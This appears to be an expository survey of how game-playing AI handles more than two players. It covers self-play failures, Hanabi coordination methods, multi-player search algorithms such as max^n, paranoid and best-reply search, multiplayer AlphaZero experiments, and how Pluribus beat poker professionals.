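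Ge and colleagues show that if payoffs lie between −1 and 1, a player's expected payoff differs by at most 2(*n* − 2)²/*N* between facing *n* − 1 random members of a pool of *N* players and facing *n* − 1 copies of the pool's average policy. For a four-player game and a pool of 10,000 people, the limit is 0.0008 points.

The learner can then play against the pool using Hedge, the update that made the rock-paper-scissors policy cycle around its equilibrium. Against fixed opponents, its average result after *T* games falls short of the best response by an amount proportional to 1/√*T*, so playing a hundred times as many games cuts the shortfall to a tenth.

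If the opponents change slowly, let *V* be the total amount by which the payoffs of the moves shift during the *T* games. A version of Hedge designed for changing conditions falls short of the current best response by an amount that grows with (*V*/*T*)^(1/3). Copying the move that one opponent made in the previous game needs no learning and limits the average loss to (*V* + 1)/*T*, though it is not designed to win. With *V* = 1,000 and a million games, Hedge's shortfall is about 0.1, before constants and logarithms, and the limit on the loss from copying is about 0.001. Copying is therefore the better choice against opponents who change too fast for the player to learn a counter-strategy. Ge and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve much on either bound in the worst case.

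### Self-play against unchanging opponents

Ge and colleagues then tested whether self-play achieves an equal share. They compared Hedge, playing against the actual opponents, whose policy never changed, with three kinds of self-play that used the same update. The first started from scratch. The second started from the opponents' policy, as if it had imitated them perfectly. The third also started from that policy but was penalized for moving away from it.

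In the majority-vote game, the opponents played 0 in 49% of rounds and 1 in 51%. The best response is to always play 1. Self-play from scratch settled on always playing 0 in 52 of 100 runs, and self-play from the opponents' policy did so in 48. With the penalty, between 42 and 50 runs settled on 0, depending on the penalty's strength. Hedge settled on 1 in all 100 runs.

The payoffs explain the near-even split. If every copy plays 1 with probability *q*, playing 1 earns 2(2*q* − 1) more than playing 0. This advantage is positive when *q* is above one half and negative when it is below, so self-play moves away from the coin toss until all copies agree. At 51%, chance variation in a few early games is enough to send it the wrong way. *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games* (2023) shows that, for a family of methods that includes Hedge, learning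 settles stably only at strict equilibria, where a player who changes alone always does worse. "All 0" and "all 1" are strict, but the coin toss is not.

The second game had 30 players and three moves, A, B and C. If more than a fifth of the players choose A, B beats A and A beats C. Otherwise, C beats B and B beats A. The opponents chose A about 40% of the time, B 60% and C almost never. B is the best move against them, and Hedge learned to play it, winning 1 point a game. Every self-play run ended on C and lost 12.67 points a game.

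Self-play fails here because its simulated opponents are copies of the learner and change along with it. At first B earns the most, so all the copies move from A to B. Once fewer than a fifth of them play A, C earns the most, so they all move to C. But the real opponents still play A 40% of the time, and against them C is the worst possible move. Self-play reaches an equilibrium that does badly against opponents who are not playing it, even though this multiplayer game involves no confusion between equilibria.

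A policy that beats a fixed group of opponents can still lose to opponents that train against it. In both games, opponents that trained against Hedge's final policy could also beat it easily.

### How much do these failures matter in practice?

Ge and colleagues designed their games to expose self-play's weaknesses and describe them as worst cases. In the majority-vote test, the opponents' policy is almost exactly on the boundary between the two equilibria, and the wrong choice loses only about 0.01 points a game, at half the stakes used above. The tests also left out lookahead search and the game-specific techniques that practical systems use. Programs based on self-play have beaten professionals at six-player poker and reached expert level in mahjong. The experiments rule out any general guarantee for self-play, but they don't measure how often it fails in games that people actually play.

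Separate evidence supports modeling one's opponents. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) reports that a method which samples possible opponent policies and weights them by how well they fit the observed play has clearly outperformed Nash equilibrium strategies against weak opponents, including in multi-player games. The paper also notes that the method can only combine the policies it has sampled, so it may never identify an opponent whose play lies outside them, however many games it observes.

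### Two players can fail together

Equilibrium selection can be just as difficult in two-player games that are not zero-sum. The best-studied example is Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five people. The players build five stacks of cards in order, for a shared score of up to 25. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own, and must rely on a limited supply of hints about the colour or number of their own cards. Good teams agree on conventions that let a hint convey more than its literal meaning.

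In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) used self-play to train agents for two-player Hanabi. The agents averaged 23.97 points when paired with themselves and 2.52 when paired with agents from separate training runs. For example, one agent hinted at a particular colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second.

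A simpler game in the same paper shows why this happens. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the 1-point levers, but nothing distinguishes it from the other eight, so two separately trained agents match only one time in nine and average 0.11 points. The 0.9-point lever is the only one a stranger can identify from the rules alone.

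Hu and colleagues built this idea into a training method called Other-Play. In each training game, the program shuffles the colour labels separately for each player, so a convention that depends on a particular colour stops working. This raised the score with separately trained partners from 2.52 to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also learned to predict which of their cards were playable. When 20 members of a board-game club played with two of the agents, they averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

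In *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), Other-Play agents scored 23.98 in three-player Hanabi with copies of themselves but 17.36 when the three agents came from different training runs, a larger drop than in the two-player game.

Randomness during training can also keep agents away from arbitrary conventions. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, proved that in cooperative games a large enough reward for random play leads an idealised learner to the same policy from every starting point. In their smallest example, two players each choose one of three moves. Each player gets 2 points if both choose the first move or both choose the second, loses 2 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and gets 1 if either chooses the third. Without the reward for randomness, training settles on the first or the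 second move, and two separately trained agents average 0. With a large enough reward, all agents learn the third move and get 1. In a memory game called Yokai, however, the amount of randomness needed to make all runs agree left the agents playing very poorly.

A high reward for randomness works well in Hanabi. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary PPO averaged 24.53 when playing with itself and 15.63 when paired across separate training runs. With a high reward for randomness, it averaged 24.48 and 24.43. But these agents had not learned human conventions, and they scored only 4.41 with a program that follows them. That program scores 21.05 with a copy of itself.

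Chirra and colleagues had more success when they told the learner which conventions its partners used. They gave a written description of the conventions to Claude Fable 5.1, a language model, which wrote a Hanabi-playing program that scored 20.25 with the convention-following program. They then trained neural networks by self-play while rewarding them for agreeing with such programs. The best of these networks scored 21.97 with the convention-following program and 24.28 with itself. Information about the actual partners solved a problem that more self-play could not, much as in the experiments of Ge and colleagues. Agents for the negotiation game Diplomacy have had similar trouble with human partners.

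### Many players, two at a time

Some games with many players keep most of the advantages of two-player ones. For example, four people can play rock-paper-scissors together, with each showing one hand to the whole table and scoring against every other player separately. MacQueen and Wright study games of this kind, called constant-sum polymatrix games, in which every player takes part in several two-player contests with a fixed total payoff and has to use the same policy in all of them.

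In these games, no-regret learners' final policies form a Nash equilibrium even after the players lose their shared history. A player's total is the sum of separate two-player contests, so correlation between two opponents' moves doesn't change the player's average total. The majority-vote game can't be split up this way. Agreeing with Ann gains a player 3 points if Bob disagrees with that player, raising their score from −2 to 1, but loses them 1 point if Bob agrees with them.

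A Nash equilibrium in a polymatrix game may be unsafe. In an example from MacQueen and Wright, player 0 can relax or defend, while players 1 and 2 can each attack player 0 or attack each other. A successful attack takes 1 point from the victim. If player 0 relaxes while the other two attack each other, their attacks cancel out and no player gains by changing strategy alone. If player 1 attacked player 0 instead, it would win a point from player 0 but lose one to player 2. But if players 1 and 2 both attack player 0, player 0 loses 2 points, whereas defending would have guaranteed it a score of 0.

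The danger disappears if the equilibrium is also stable within each contest taken separately, so that player 1 could not gain against player 0 even if player 2 did not exist. MacQueen and Wright prove a version of this for games that fit the description only roughly. Let γ be the most a player could gain in any one contest by changing policy, and let δ be the largest difference between the real payoffs and those of the nearest polymatrix game. With *n* players, a policy learned in self-play then loses at most

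$$(n-1)\gamma + 2\delta$$

compared with its training result, whatever the new opponents do. If both numbers are small, self-play is nearly as dependable as it is with two players.

MacQueen and Wright suspect that self-play works in multi-player poker because good players avoid many of the moves that keep the game from splitting into two-player contests. The whole game does not split this way, because the value of a bet can depend on whether two opponents both fold. A small card game they constructed splits exactly only after they remove the option of folding a winning card, which no sensible player would use.

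They tested the idea on three-player Leduc poker, which has eight cards and two rounds of betting. They trained policies in 900 runs of a fast version of counterfactual regret minimisation, then searched for the polymatrix game that best matched how these policies played. The fit was close, with an average δ of 0.009 and γ of 0.004. The resulting limits on losses were on average about 2.5 times the largest losses they observed when policies from different runs met. The policies were also much nearer to a Nash equilibrium than earlier work had suggested. No player could gain more than 0.013 by changing strategy alone, whereas a 2010 study had put the figure at 0.130. A toy version of Hanabi, in which separately trained partners fail, gave much higher values of both δ and γ.

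The policies in the Leduc test played only against others trained by the same algorithm, so the result does not cover human opponents or differently trained programs. Texas hold'em is too large to check the same way, and MacQueen and Wright can only conjecture why the algorithm succeeds there.

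## Can AlphaZero's method simply be given more players?

AlphaZero's method is easiest to try with more players in board games with open information, because nobody holds hidden cards or has to bluff. Chinese checkers, for example, allows up to six players. But AlphaZero's search flips the sign of its value estimate at every turn, which only makes sense if whatever helps one player hurts the next one equally.

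### Searching with one number

Minimax, the classic search for two-player zero-sum games, depends on the same fact. *Multi-Player Games* (Sturtevant, 2003) gives an example in which player 1 has two moves. After the first, player 2 can choose between positions worth 5 and 9 to player 1, and after the second, between positions worth 1 and 3. Player 2 wants player 1 to get as little as possible, so the moves are worth 5 and 1, and player 1 picks the first.

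The search can also skip some positions, a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning. Suppose one move is worth 5, and the search then finds that player 2 can answer the other with a position worth 1. That other move is worth at most 1, so the remaining replies to it don't matter. With *b* moves available at each turn, a full search *d* turns deep examines about *b^d* positions. Pruning reduces this to about *b*^(*d*/2) if the search tries the best moves first. For 30 moves and six turns, that means tens of thousands of positions instead of 729 million.

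### Three players at the table

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carl are playing for points. Ann moves left or right, Bob picks one of two replies, and the search stops and estimates each player's final score. The numbers come from *Best-Reply Search for Multi-Player Games* by Schadd and Winands.

| Ann's move | Bob's reply | Ann | Bob | Carl | Ann minus the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | A | 6 | 2 | 6 | −2 |
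| Left | B | 4 | 1 | 6 | −3 |
| Right | C | 7 | 2 | 9 | −4 |
| Right | D | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The max^n algorithm, which Luckhardt and Irani published in 1986, keeps one value per player and assumes that each player maximises their own. If Ann goes left, Bob chooses 2 points over 1, which gives Ann 6. If she goes right, Bob gets 2 points whichever option he chooses. If the program breaks ties by taking the first option, Ann expects 7 points and moves right.

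Paranoid search treats all the other players as a single opponent. It subtracts Bob's and Carl's points from Ann's, as in the last column, and assumes that Bob picks the lower result. Left is then worth −3 and right −4, so Ann moves left. The −3 assumes that Bob would give up a point of his own to hurt her. In another version, the opponents ignore their own scores and minimise Ann's. Left is then worth 4 and right 5, so she moves right instead.

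After Ann moves right, Bob scores the same with either reply, but Carl finishes first if Bob chooses C, and Ann does if he chooses D. Bob can't win, but he decides who will, which makes him what game players call a kingmaker. If the program breaks the tie the other way, Ann expects 5 points from moving right, and max^n chooses left for her instead. She could not learn which reply Bob prefers by searching deeper. This problem can't occur in a two-player zero-sum game, because two results that are equal for Bob are also equal for Ann. Max^n finds an equilibrium, but with three players there may be several, and the tie-breaking rule determines which one it finds.

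The tree also shows another weakness of max^n, which is that it can lead a player to second place. It sends Ann right for 7 points, even though it expects Carl to get 9. *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Multi-Player Perfect-Information Games* (Cohen-Solal, 2026) notes that players usually want to outscore their opponents rather than score as many points as possible. A program can count wins and losses instead of points, but then a player who is certain to lose has no preference among the possible winners, so kingmaker positions become more common.

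### Looking far enough ahead

Max^n also makes it hard to skip branches, because Bob's preferences are a poor guide to Ann's score. Pruning is still possible if the players' scores have a fixed total and cannot fall below some minimum. *On Pruning Techniques for Multi-Player Games* (Sturtevant and Korf, 2000) tested this on Sergeant Major, a three-player card game. Two pruning methods each cut the number of positions by a factor of about 100, and combining them cut it by a further factor of 19. Paranoid search cut it by another factor of three.

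Paranoid search turns the game into a two-sided one, so it can use ordinary alpha-beta pruning. In the best case it examines about *b*^(*d*(*n*−1)/*n*) positions, where *n* is the number of players, *b* the number of moves available each turn and *d* the number of turns searched. For three players, 30 moves per turn and six turns, that is 810,000 positions, compared with 729 million for max^n without pruning.

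The drawback of paranoid search is excessive pessimism. Sturtevant gives an example from Hearts, where players try to avoid penalty points. Player 1 can lead the queen of spades, which gives 13 points to whoever takes it. Player 3 would normally have to take it and end up with all 19 remaining points. Paranoid search assumes that player 2 will take the queen instead, accepting 13 points to give player 1 six. It therefore chooses a certain 5 points over leading the queen. Deeper search can make this worse. Schadd and Winands cite a result for three-player Rolit, a version of Othello, on a 6×6 board. Against two opponents who cooperate perfectly, the first or second player cannot score at all and the third gets one point, so a paranoid program that searched to the end of the game would rate nearly all its moves as equally bad.

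Schadd and Winands proposed best-reply search as a compromise. Between two of Ann's turns, only the opponent with the most damaging reply moves, and the others pass. Ann's moves therefore come up more often in the search. In six-player Chinese checkers with five seconds per move, paranoid search looked about five turns ahead, which included only one of the program's own moves, while best-reply search included three.

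They tested the idea by having different programs play each other for at least 1,000 games per setting. In Chinese checkers, best-reply players won 72% to 88% of games against max^n players and 57% to 76% against paranoid ones. Best-reply players also beat both in Focus, a game of stacking and capturing pieces. In Rolit they beat max^n but won between 29% and 58% of games against paranoid players, depending on the thinking time and the number of players.

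Skipping turns can create positions that break the rules. In Hearts, for example, players would end up with different numbers of cards. A later version, BRS+, avoids this by giving the other opponents preselected moves instead of making them pass. Baier and Kaisers generalised it further, and their version beat BRS+, max^n and paranoid search in Chinese checkers with three, four and six players.

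### A network with several values

Schadd and Winands judged positions with formulas and tables prepared in advance. A neural network that learns to judge them, as AlphaZero's does, needs one value output per player. Petosa and Balch made this change in *Multiplayer AlphaZero* (2019) and left the rest of the method largely intact.

When a game ends, the rules now return a list of results, such as (1, −1, −1) if the first of three players wins. The search also keeps an average for each player on every move it tries. At each position, the player to move uses their own average in the formula that selects moves, so the program no longer flips any signs. If the network values a new position at (0.2, −0.4, −0.6), the search adds 0.2 to player 1's average all the way back up the path, −0.4 to player 2's and −0.6 to player 3's. This is max^n inside AlphaZero's tree search. In the training formula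 only the value term changes, to an average over the *n* players:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i - v_i)^2$$

Each player *i* now has a separate result *z_i* and estimate *v_i*.

The extra outputs add almost no computation, but they don't resolve Bob's tie. A player who is sure to lose gets −1 whoever wins, so both moves have the same value. The choice then depends on the policy's move probabilities and the search's exploration term. The program learned those probabilities from games against copies of itself, and other players may choose differently.

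### Early tests

Petosa and Balch had one desktop computer, so they chose small games. Tic-Tac-Mo is three-player tic-tac-toe on a 3×5 board. Connect 3x3 is a three-player version of Connect 4 in which a player needs three in a row to win. They trained a network on each game for about 18 hours, using 50 simulations per move compared with DeepMind's 800.

The trained program then faced two copies of a plain tree search, which has no network and judges positions by playing random games to the end. In Tic-Tac-Mo, the trained program with 50 simulations did at least as well as plain search with 3,000 and never lost. In Connect 3x3, it tied or outscored every plain-search opponent. However, each match had only six games, and in one case an untrained program with 50 simulations did better than the trained one against the same opponents.

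Four graduate students also each played six games of Tic-Tac-Mo and six of Connect 3x3 against two copies of the program, which now used 500 simulations per move. The students won none of the 24 Tic-Tac-Mo games and tied ten. They won five of the 24 Connect 3x3 games and lost 19. The program's 79% win rate in Connect 3x3 is not decisive, because it held two of the three seats and would win 67% of games on average if all three players were equally strong. In that case, the students would still win five or fewer of 24 games about one time in seven.

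Driss, Arjonilla and colleagues (2024) tried a harder game, three-player Go on a 5×5 board, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 5*5 Multiplayer Go*. The network predicted each player's points, partly because playing for points reduces the number of kingmaker positions. Early in training, plain tree search often played some of the seats so that the first games weren't completely random. After 50,000 games and 120 hours, the program averaged about 16, 10 and 11 points in the three seats against plain tree search. When plain search played all three seats, the averages were 11.5, 7.1 and 6.3. Most of the improvement came in the first 60 hours.

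Moving first, the AlphaZero program averaged 16.2 points against plain search, 13.3 against copies of itself and 11 against Descent, a learning program that uses a value network but no policy. Descent, moving first, averaged between 11.9 and 12.7 against each of the same three opponents. Driss and colleagues conclude that the AlphaZero program had learned an aggressive style that works against weak and medium defences but not against good ones.

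### When simple opponents were better teachers

*Colosseum RL* (Shmakov, Lanier and colleagues, 2019) presents a testing framework built around multi-player tic-tac-toe, Blokus and Tron. In Blokus, up to four players compete for space on the board with differently shaped tiles. In Tron, each player leaves a wall behind and tries not to crash. Shmakov and colleagues chose these games because they allow kingmaker positions or short-term alliances against one player.

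Their learning experiment used Tron with four players on a 15×15 board and no search. They trained nine agents with PPO for 2.72 million steps each. Three learned only against simple hand-written programs, two by self-play against a delayed copy, and four against a mixture of their own past versions. The nine agents and three hand-written programs then played a tournament of 25,000 games.

The two strongest agents had trained against hand-written opponents that moved at random 5% or 25% of the time. A third agent, whose training opponents always moved at random, came eighth of the twelve. Agents trained by self-play and its variants took most of the places in between. The result resembles Ge and colleagues' experiments, in which learning against the actual opponents beat self-play. But the tournament favoured the top two agents, because about two thirds of a trained agent's games included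 at least one hand-written program, the kind of opponent those two had trained against. Shmakov and colleagues call the analysis preliminary.

### Which search works best with a learned network?

Cohen-Solal compared the searches again in 2026, this time with learned values, on eight games for three or four players. The games included Blokus, three-player Hex and several new multi-player versions of Othello and Amazons. For each game, Cohen-Solal trained 30 networks by self-play for ten days each. Each search then had ten seconds per move against opponents using ordinary max^n, over 2,700 to 3,600 matches per game.

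The best search method was a new version of max^n that keeps extending the line of play that currently looks best, instead of searching every line to the same depth. It then plays the move it has examined most often, which makes it less sensitive to a single mistaken estimate. With each win scored as 100 and each loss as −100, it averaged −16 across the eight games, while ordinary max^n, paranoid search and BRS+ all scored about −33. A player as strong as its opponents would win a quarter of its four-player games and score −50, so a negative score doesn't necessarily mean weak play.

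The ranking varied by game. In a four-player version of Othello, ignoring draws, the new search won about 44% of its games and paranoid search only about 10%. In Blokus, paranoid search did best, winning about 32% against 27% for the new search. *Visualising Multiplayer Game Spaces* (2022) cites work showing similar variation, with paranoid search beating max^n in four-player chess but the max^n form of tree search doing better in three-player Chinese checkers.

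The search closest to AlphaZero's, a tree search that uses learned values, averaged −50, compared with −35 for ordinary max^n under the same conditions. But it lacked AlphaZero's learned move probabilities, which normally steer the simulations. It also did best at the least exploratory of the four settings Cohen-Solal tried, so an even less exploratory setting might have done better. All the opponents used max^n, so a search that assumes max^n play modeled them accurately. It would not accurately model people who gang up on the leader.

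### Catan, Risk and human opponents

Catan, in which three or four players collect and trade resources to build settlements, adds dice and a randomly arranged board. *Seeding for Success* (2025) trained a value function on games between successively stronger tree-search programs, then measured how often the first player won on different boards. The average was 22%, but for 95% of boards the figure lay between 4% and 56%. A few games on one board are therefore weak evidence of how strong a program is.

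Some recent work on Catan and Risk uses language models instead of networks trained on the game, so it does not test AlphaZero's method. *Agents of Change* (2025) measures such agents against a Catan program that looks two moves ahead and scores positions with hand-written rules. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) has them play Risk under time limits, where a player wins by controlling 65% of the territory.

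The only human opponents in the AlphaZero-style experiments described here were Petosa and Balch's students, who were new to the games, and those games had no experts. Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players see only part of the map, does have human rankings. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, by Straka and Schmid, describes an agent that reached first place among more than 5,000 players. Their simulator also supports free-for-all games with any number of players, but the agent earned its ranking in one-on-one games.

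## How did programs come to beat professionals at six-player poker?

In July 2019, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook reported that their program Pluribus had beaten some of the world's best professionals at six-player poker. Facebook AI (2019) called it the first program to beat top professionals in any major benchmark game with more than two players or teams. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes how they built it.

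Pluribus learned by self-play, but it was not a deep reinforcement learning system. It had no neural network and instead learned a large table of numbers. Plaat makes the same point about Libratus, the 2017 two-player poker program that Pluribus builds on.

The game is no-limit Texas hold'em. Each of the six players starts a hand with $10,000 in chips and receives two private cards. Before play begins, one player must bet $50 and another must bet $100 (the big blind). There are four rounds of betting, and the dealer turns three shared cards face up after the first round and one more after each of the next two. At each turn a player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the highest bet) or raise. The pot goes to the last player left or, if several remain, to the one with the best five cards.

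"No-limit" means a player can raise by any whole-dollar amount up to all their chips. Facebook AI says that storing one number for every action in every situation would take more bytes than there are atoms in the universe.

Brown and Sandholm aimed to build a program that consistently beats strong humans, rather than to find an equilibrium policy, because no equilibrium policy is safe with six players.

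### Grouping bets and hands

Betting $200 has nearly the same effect as betting $201, so Pluribus considers only between one and 14 bet sizes at each decision, depending on the situation. It also groups similar hands, so it may play a straight (five cards in sequence) the same way whether its top card is a nine or a ten, though the ten-high straight is slightly better.

Grouping hands can erase small differences that matter against experts, so in a real match Pluribus groups them only when analyzing later betting rounds, never the current one.

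### The blueprint

Pluribus first computed a policy, which Brown and Sandholm call the blueprint, for the whole simplified game. It used a version of counterfactual regret minimisation that samples hands instead of going through every possible one.

In each iteration, the algorithm picks one of the six players to update. It deals a random hand and plays it out using everyone's current policies, which are random at first. It then goes back over the chosen player's decisions and calculates how much better or worse each alternative would have done, taking into account the decisions that would have followed. It can do this because it controls all six seats and knows how each player would have replied. AlphaZero's self-play, by contrast, records the result of only the game its copies actually played.

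The algorithm adds up these differences for each move, and the totals are called regrets. Suppose that in one situation, calling would have earned a total of $300 more than the player's actual play, raising $100 more and folding $200 less. Under the standard rule, the player drops moves with negative regret and chooses among the others in proportion to their regrets, so it now calls 75% of the time and raises 25%.

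The first iterations are nearly worthless because everyone is playing at random, but their regrets stay in the total. To reduce their influence faster, the algorithm weights early iterations by their number, so the tenth counts ten times as much as the first. After 1,000 iterations weighted this way, the first makes up about two millionths of the total instead of one thousandth. In 95% of iterations, the algorithm also skips moves with very bad regrets. In *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm guess that the first change made learning about three times faster and the second about twice as fast.

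Computing the blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours. Renting that computing power would have cost about $144 in 2019. The team used no graphics processors, which most deep learning depends on.

As with other no-regret methods, nothing guarantees that the blueprint approaches a Nash equilibrium with more than two players.

### Search during a hand

The blueprint is coarse, so Pluribus generally relies on it only in the first betting round, where there are few enough situations to treat every hand separately. From the second round on, it searches for a better policy for its current situation.

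Ordinary lookahead search assigns a fixed value to each position where it stops, which fails when information is hidden, as it did in rock-paper-scissors. Libratus avoided the problem by searching only late in a hand, when it could calculate to the end. DeepStack trained neural networks to estimate values for different beliefs about the hidden cards. Both approaches require too much computation with six players.

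Pluribus also stops its search early, but it lets each remaining player pick one of four ways to play the rest of the hand instead of assuming that everyone follows one fixed policy. Players pick without seeing each other's choices. They can use the blueprint itself or one of three versions of it that lean towards folding, calling or raising. If Pluribus considers a lopsided policy, the simulated opponents can switch to whichever version does best against it, just as a rock-paper-scissors player can switch to always playing paper against someone who always plays rock.

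If Pluribus never bluffed, its bets would reveal its cards. So it works out how it would play every hand it could be holding, balances its bets and bluffs across those hands, and then looks up the move for its actual cards.

The search starts from the beginning of the current betting round, even if several players have already acted. It keeps Pluribus's own earlier moves fixed but allows for opponents having played differently than predicted. Brown and Sandholm consider the limited lookahead their most important improvement and estimate that it cut the computation and memory needed by a factor of at least 100,000.

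A search takes one to 33 seconds on two ordinary processors, while AlphaGo used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics processors against Lee Sedol in 2016.

### When search makes a policy worse

In two-player zero-sum games, some search methods come with a proof that refining a policy during play never makes it more exploitable. Pluribus's search has no such proof, and the difficulty of finding equilibria is only part of the reason. With two players, the program loses whatever its opponent gains, so a search that protects the program's result also limits the opponent's. But with three or more, money can move between opponents without changing the program's result, so protecting that result no longer limits what each opponent can win.

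Li and Huang (2026) give an example in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, retold here with players named Ann, Bob and Carl. Nobody loses chips when Ann plays her blueprint move, so Bob has no reason to defend. Her search finds another move that takes a chip from Bob and gives one to Carl. Ann's result is the same, so the search can choose that move. But Bob could now gain a chip by defending, so the three policies are no longer in equilibrium.

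Li and Huang prove a limit on this kind of damage. Let Gap be the most any one player could gain by changing policy alone, σ⁰ the blueprint and σ¹ the policies after the search. Then

$$\text{Gap}(\sigma^1) \le \text{Gap}(\sigma^0) + A + \Theta + \sum_q M_q + \varepsilon$$

*A* is what the searcher could have gained over the blueprint in this part of the game, and ε is the part of that gain the search missed. *M_q* is how much opponent *q* could now win beyond *q*'s expected winnings under the blueprint. Θ measures how much the players' total payoff can vary, and is zero in poker unless the casino takes a cut. A program can calculate the limit after each search and keep the blueprint if the limit is too high.

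They tested this on Leduc poker and on Kuhn poker, an even smaller game. With three players, a search without safeguards raised the gap noticeably in 80% of updates in Kuhn poker and 12% in Leduc. The standard method from two-player poker did so in 29% of updates in Kuhn and 2% in Leduc. The check caught every harmful update but also rejected some harmless ones. In Leduc, it rejected 14% of the standard method's updates, though only 2% did harm.

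In six-player tests, the check took 27 seconds but the search took 170 minutes, so it is unclear whether the method could work at the speed of a real hold'em match. A program with a larger gap doesn't necessarily lose more against actual opponents. Brown and Sandholm write that search methods without a guarantee can do extremely badly but usually play better in practice.

Another 2026 paper by Li and Huang, *ICM Out! Better Tournament Strategy from Computed Continuations, vs. Solvers and LLMs*, studies the end of a tournament, with three players left and prizes of $750,000, $250,000 and nothing. Each player can only go all in or fold, which makes the game small enough to compute for every division of chips among the players. Poker players usually convert chips into expected prize money with a formula that ignores who acts next. A policy based on values computed from the tournament earned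 an average of $214 more per hand than one based on the formula. It also did better against opponents that language models had designed. The study included no human players.

### The matches against professionals

In the first of two kinds of match, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals over 12 days. The five came from a pool of 13 players who had each won more than $1 million playing poker. They agreed not to collude and played under aliases, though Pluribus's identity was not hidden. To encourage them to play well, the team divided $50,000 among them according to results, with each player earning between $0.40 and $1.60 a hand.

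After a correction for luck, Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. That is $4.80 a hand when the big blind is $100. Poker players consider 100 thousandths an extremely high win rate.

The evidence that Pluribus was winning at all is weaker than its win rate suggests. Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.028, the probability of a result at least this good if Pluribus were only breaking even. A test that also counted equally large losses would give about 0.056, and the 95% confidence interval for the true win rate runs from about −1 to 97.

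The match ran 13 hands past the planned 10,000, and Brown and Sandholm left out the extra hands. Including them would have raised the average from 47.7 to 50.9 and brought the p-value to about 0.021, the figure that Facebook AI gives.

In the second kind of match, one professional played against five copies of Pluribus. Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands and together lost an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15 and a p-value of 0.014. Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best player in the world at this form of poker, played 5,000 hands after the paper was finished. He lost 5 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 10, so his loss was too small to distinguish statistically from breaking even.

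The first match is a better test of whether a policy learned in self-play fails against unfamiliar opponents, because the five copies in the second match had all learned the same policy. Together, the results make it likely that Pluribus was stronger than most of these professionals.

Pluribus never adapted to its opponents, and the professionals could track its habits, but its win rate stayed fairly steady over the 12 days. Brown and Sandholm take this as a sign that the professionals found no weakness they could exploit. But people had also failed for years to find the weakness in the Go program KataGo, until researchers trained another program to look for it. Outsiders can't easily run the same test on Pluribus, because Brown and Sandholm did not release the code, on the grounds that people play poker for money.

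### Taking out the luck

Luck can hide large differences in poker skill. In 2015, four professionals finished 80,000 hands of two-player hold'em $732,713 ahead of Claudico, an earlier Carnegie Mellon program. According to a university press release by Spice and Watts, the result was still a statistical tie.

Pluribus's 10,000 hands were informative only because of AIVAT, a correction method for two-player poker that Burch, Schmid and colleagues developed in *AIVAT* (2016). It replaces the effects of lucky and unlucky events with their averages. If a program is dealt two aces, for example, AIVAT subtracts roughly the average value of that hand from its result.

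The same idea works for the program's own random choices. Suppose Pluribus bluffs 30% of the time in some situation and checks (declines to bet) the other 70%, and the advance estimates are that a bluff is worth $50 there and a check −$10. The average before Pluribus chooses is 0.3 × 50 − 0.7 × 10 = $8. If Pluribus bluffs, AIVAT subtracts the $42 difference between $50 and $8 from Pluribus's final result. If it checks, AIVAT adds $18. These corrections average out to zero, since 0.3 × 42 = 0.7 × 18 = 12.6, so they can't favour Pluribus in the long run. This is true even if the estimates are wrong, though poor estimates remove less of the luck.

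AIVAT also accounts for every hand that Pluribus could have held. The opponents could not see its cards, so they would have acted the same way whichever it had.

In the match with five professionals, the correction cut the standard error from 88 to 25. Without it, the same precision would have taken about 12 times as many hands. The correction works less well for individual human players, because nobody knows how likely they were to choose each move.

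Before the correction, Pluribus had lost 70 thousandths of a big blind per hand, or about $70,000 in chips over the match, according to Kim and Sandholm (2026) in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*. Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker* reported that Pluribus took in about $480 from its opponents every 100 hands, but that is the corrected estimate, not its actual winnings. The two figures are compatible because the raw result has a large standard error.

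Kim and Sandholm also show how the method can give wrong results. When they fitted the estimates to the Pluribus hands after the match, the corrected results showed all 14 players winning more than two big blinds per hand, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. With other estimates, they could "prove" that any given player had won, or that the same player had lost. They therefore recommend choosing the estimates before anyone sees the data, and they say the original Pluribus analysis was correct.

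Other researchers can't fully check that analysis, because they don't know how likely Pluribus was to make each move. Kim and Sandholm's own corrections, which used only the public hands, gave estimates between −98 and −22, with standard errors of 75 to 99. Those errors are too large to confirm or refute the published 48.

### Six players at the table, two in the hand

Brown called six-player poker "the final milestone" in the game, according to Scientific American's *Humans Fold*. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) are less satisfied with it as a test of play among many opponents. In most hold'em hands, nearly everyone folds in the first betting round and only two players play out the rest of the hand. Pluribus's success may therefore be weak evidence of how well programs would play games in which three or more players stay involved throughout.

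The objection has some force, since the difficult search happens after the first round, when most opponents have usually folded. It also fits MacQueen and Wright's idea that good poker players avoid moves that keep the game from splitting into two-player contests. But a player deciding whether to fold in the first round must consider five opponents, and those still in the hand must consider what the others' folds reveal. Dewey and colleagues do not say what share of hands come down to two players.

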